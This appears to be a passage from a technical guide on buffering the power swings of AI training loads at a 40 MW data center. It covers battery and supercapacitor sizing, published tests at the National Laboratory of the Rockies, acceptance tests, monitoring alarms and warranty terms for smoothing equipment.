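Removing a fast swing takes little storage. At a 100 MW site, each half-cycle of the 16 Hz swing uses only about 0.2 kWh more or less than the average. But the simulated device also smoothed slower changes, down to 0.01 Hz, or one cycle every 100 seconds. If it worked like a simple filter, smoothing a lasting 40 MW step would require about 180 kWh of storage, roughly a thousand times as much. A buyer who needs to protect only a shaft could therefore consider a much smaller device.

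Bana and colleagues assumed enough storage to match the data center's rated load and left the sizing to each project. They left power changes slower than 0.01 Hz to the grid or other equipment, so an islanded turbine would be fully exposed to them. They didn't build the device for this test, measure a real shaft or calculate how much fatigue it avoided. Because the device sits at the main connection, it wouldn't protect the UPS.

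### Sizing a battery for a 32 MW step

Suppose a 40 MW training load suddenly drops by 32 MW and the generators can accept a change of 2 MW per second. A steady ramp takes 32 ÷ 2 = 16 seconds. The battery absorbs 32 MW at first and nothing at the end, so the energy is

½ × 32 MW × 16 s = 256 MJ, or about 71 kWh.

A 71 kWh battery could hold this energy but couldn't absorb it fast enough, because 32 MW would fill it 450 times an hour, a rate of 450C. Batteries designed for high power often sustain only a few C. With the 2.4C cells in the Stanford prototype, the battery would need 13.3 MWh of capacity.

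Other requirements increase the size further:

| Requirement | Minimum battery |
|---|---|
| Steady ramp of 2 MW per second | 71 kWh |
| Stanford's filter, which starts at 2 MW per second and then slows | 142 kWh |
| The same, with room for a rise or a fall from half charge | 284 kWh |
| Handling 32 MW at 2.4C | 13.3 MWh |
| The same after aging reduces the battery's power by 20% | 16.7 MWh |
| Ten years of one-second dips every 22 seconds, at 5,000 full cycles | 25.5 MWh |

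The last row assumes that shallow cycles wear the battery as much as deep ones, which is probably too pessimistic. Even so, power and battery life matter far more than the energy in a single event. A 40 MW version of the Stanford design would have a battery of about 30 MWh, which seems oversized but is close to what this example needs.

The designer could choose cells that run at 10C and install only 3.2 MWh. That battery would go through 11 full cycles a day and, by the same count, reach 5,000 cycles in about 15 months. Each cell would also run hotter, and the cooling system must remove the heat fast enough even when dips come more often.

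Supercapacitors could cover the first few seconds and let the designer use a smaller battery. Alternatively, the GPUs could ramp down slowly after a job failure, leaving the battery to handle only the routine dips. This costs less but depends on the GPUs still working during the failure. If a breaker disconnects the racks, only storage or a separate load outside the racks can replace the lost demand.

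If the battery also serves as backup, it needs a reserve that the smoothing controls must not use. Five minutes of backup at 40 MW takes 3.3 MWh. If ten 3.2 MW units do the smoothing and one fails, 3.2 MW of the step is left unsmoothed, so the owner should install at least eleven.

### Tests at the National Laboratory of the Rockies

NLR can test smoothing equipment at a scale between a laboratory rack and a working campus. It has grid simulators rated at 7 MVA and about 20 MVA. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that NLR can imitate a very weak grid and a line with series capacitors, and that it records voltage and current 50,000 times a second. In one test, a simulated AI load changed within 10 milliseconds by 80% of the rating of a 2.2 MVA inverter.

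The most relevant published tests were of AI UPS, an ON.energy product that connects at medium voltage, upstream of the building's lower-voltage equipment. In January 2026, ON.energy announced that it had finished building a unit at the laboratory. The smaller simulator then imitated the AI load while the larger one imitated the grid.

Wallen and colleagues report that the load's fluctuations didn't appear in the power drawn from the grid. When the load suddenly collapsed, grid demand fell slowly, and the voltage supplied to the load stayed within limits. The unit also went through a complete loss of grid voltage lasting 100 milliseconds. According to the company's own announcement, summarized in North American Clean Energy's *ON.energy Demonstrates Zero-Voltage Ride-Through for AI Data Centers in Independent Testing*, the tests covered all of ERCOT's proposed voltage ride-through requirements.

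These are the strongest public hardware results for a multi-megawatt device, but they don't show how its batteries would age over several years. A buyer should ask ON.energy for the full recordings, including the largest remaining power swing and the battery temperature.

More results may come from tests that Prevalon, which makes a battery-based stabilizer, has announced with the laboratory. The tests cover gas turbines, fuel cells and piston engines. In May 2026, the laboratory also opened a test site called Agora with a 2 MW grid simulator. *NLR Launches Agora, First-of-Its-Kind Large-Load Grid Integration Test Bed* (National Laboratory of the Rockies, 2026) lists Schneider Electric, Compass Datacenters and Verrus among the site's early users. Agora's stated focus is helping data centers support the grid, so its tests may produce little evidence about equipment life.

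### Acceptance tests

The owner should agree on numerical limits before buying the equipment and hold back part of the payment until the equipment meets them. The limits below are for the 40 MW example. Tests should start with a load simulator, so that a mistake can't interrupt a training job. Vertiv, a maker of power equipment, offers one for testing on site.

1. **Replay a recorded training load.** The recording should come from the same type of rack and keep its sharp edges. Run it for at least 24 hours, so that any drift in the battery's charge level has time to appear. Then repeat the test with real racks. The generator-side power should stay within 2 MW per second, and its content at each torsional mode should stay below the turbine maker's limit.
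2. **Stop a job suddenly at full power.** Stop the smoothing software at the same moment, as a real crash might. Do this with the battery near the top of its normal charge range, when it has the least room to absorb energy. Then restart the job with the battery near the bottom of the range. The 2 MW per second limit should hold both times.
3. **Disconnect one smoothing unit while the load is swinging.** The others should take over without exceeding their current limits, and an alarm should sound. If the site has only one central battery, the test should show that the operator can reduce the training load gradually before the generators suffer damage.
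4. **Run on the generators alone.** Use the smallest number of generators that the site's rules allow. Begin with a swing of a few megawatts and increase it in stages, while measuring each machine's power, speed, vibration and exhaust temperature. Once that works, trip one generator. This test shows whether the battery and the generators' speed controls work against each other.
5. **Repeat the tests after a change.** New chips, GPU firmware, training software, UPS settings or a much larger job can all change the swings. A one-hour replay and one sudden stop may be enough after a small software update, but a new generation of chips justifies the full sequence.

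These tests need waveform recorders on both sides of the smoothing equipment because normal rack meters aren't good enough. Meta's rack meters average readings over one second and report every few seconds, and Ardestani and colleagues found that they consistently overstated power compared with an oscilloscope. Mughees and colleagues warn that, with slow measurements, a device can pass its acceptance test while operating under damaging conditions.

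An islanded site can't run the first three tests on the public grid. Its owner should complete them with the load simulator, then bring in real racks a few at a time.

### Alarms that would catch early wear

Operators can't rely on circuit breakers to detect harmful swings. Ardestani and colleagues note that one of Meta's power panels may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, while a training load can rise and fall hundreds of times in that time. The following settings are reasonable starting points for the 40 MW site with a 25.5 MWh battery, but the manufacturers' limits should replace them where available.

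| Measurement | Trigger | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Generator-side ramp | Above 2 MW per second | Smoothing has failed or is too small |
| Power at a torsional mode | Half the turbine maker's limit | Unstable controls or a new job rhythm |
| Battery use | Above 1.4 full cycles a day, averaged over a week | Replacement will come before year ten |
| Battery resistance | 20% above its original value | Loss of power that a capacity test could miss |
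| Charge level | Outside 40–60% for an hour | Faulty control or too little capacity |
| Current or temperature in one string | 15% more current than average, or 5 °C hotter | Uneven loading or poor cooling |
| GPU smoothing counter | More than 1.7% of its life used in a month | The feature won't last five years |
| Smoothing status | Off in any rack during training | A software update or failed unit |

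Choukse and colleagues also recommend a fast safeguard that continuously checks the power for dangerous frequencies. It would first slow the chips slightly and disconnect equipment only if that failed. Disconnection should be the last resort on an islanded site because suddenly losing the load also strains the generators.

### Warranty terms

Suppliers don't appear to publish standard warranty terms for smoothing a training load, so the buyer has to negotiate them. An ordinary battery or turbine warranty may not mention rapid swings at all. The contracts should include:

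- **The actual duty.** Attach the recorded load to the contract, with the permitted temperature and number of hours a year. A phrase such as "suitable for AI" isn't specific enough to enforce.
- **A definition of a cycle.** The contract should say whether the supplier counts every small reversal or only total energy. The 22-second load produces 3,927 reversals a day but only 1.4 full cycles in a 25.5 MWh battery.
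- **Guaranteed power as well as capacity.** A battery that retains 80% of its capacity may still be unable to absorb 32 MW.
- **Turbine and engine limits by frequency.** One limit for the total swing could permit a small but damaging oscillation at a torsional mode.
- **The life of the GPU smoothing feature.** The supplier should state what happens when the counter runs out, including whether the GPU keeps working and who pays for a replacement.
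- **Software changes.** The contract should specify which updates require a new test and whether the warranty continues in the meantime.
- **Access to data and failed parts.** Both sides should have the same recordings, and neither should discard a cracked shaft or worn battery before an independent laboratory can examine it.

If equipment fails, the turbine, battery and GPU suppliers may blame one another's products. To reduce that risk, the owner can make one company responsible for the power measured at the generator terminals. That company will probably charge more, but it will have a reason to test the whole system before the first training job begins.
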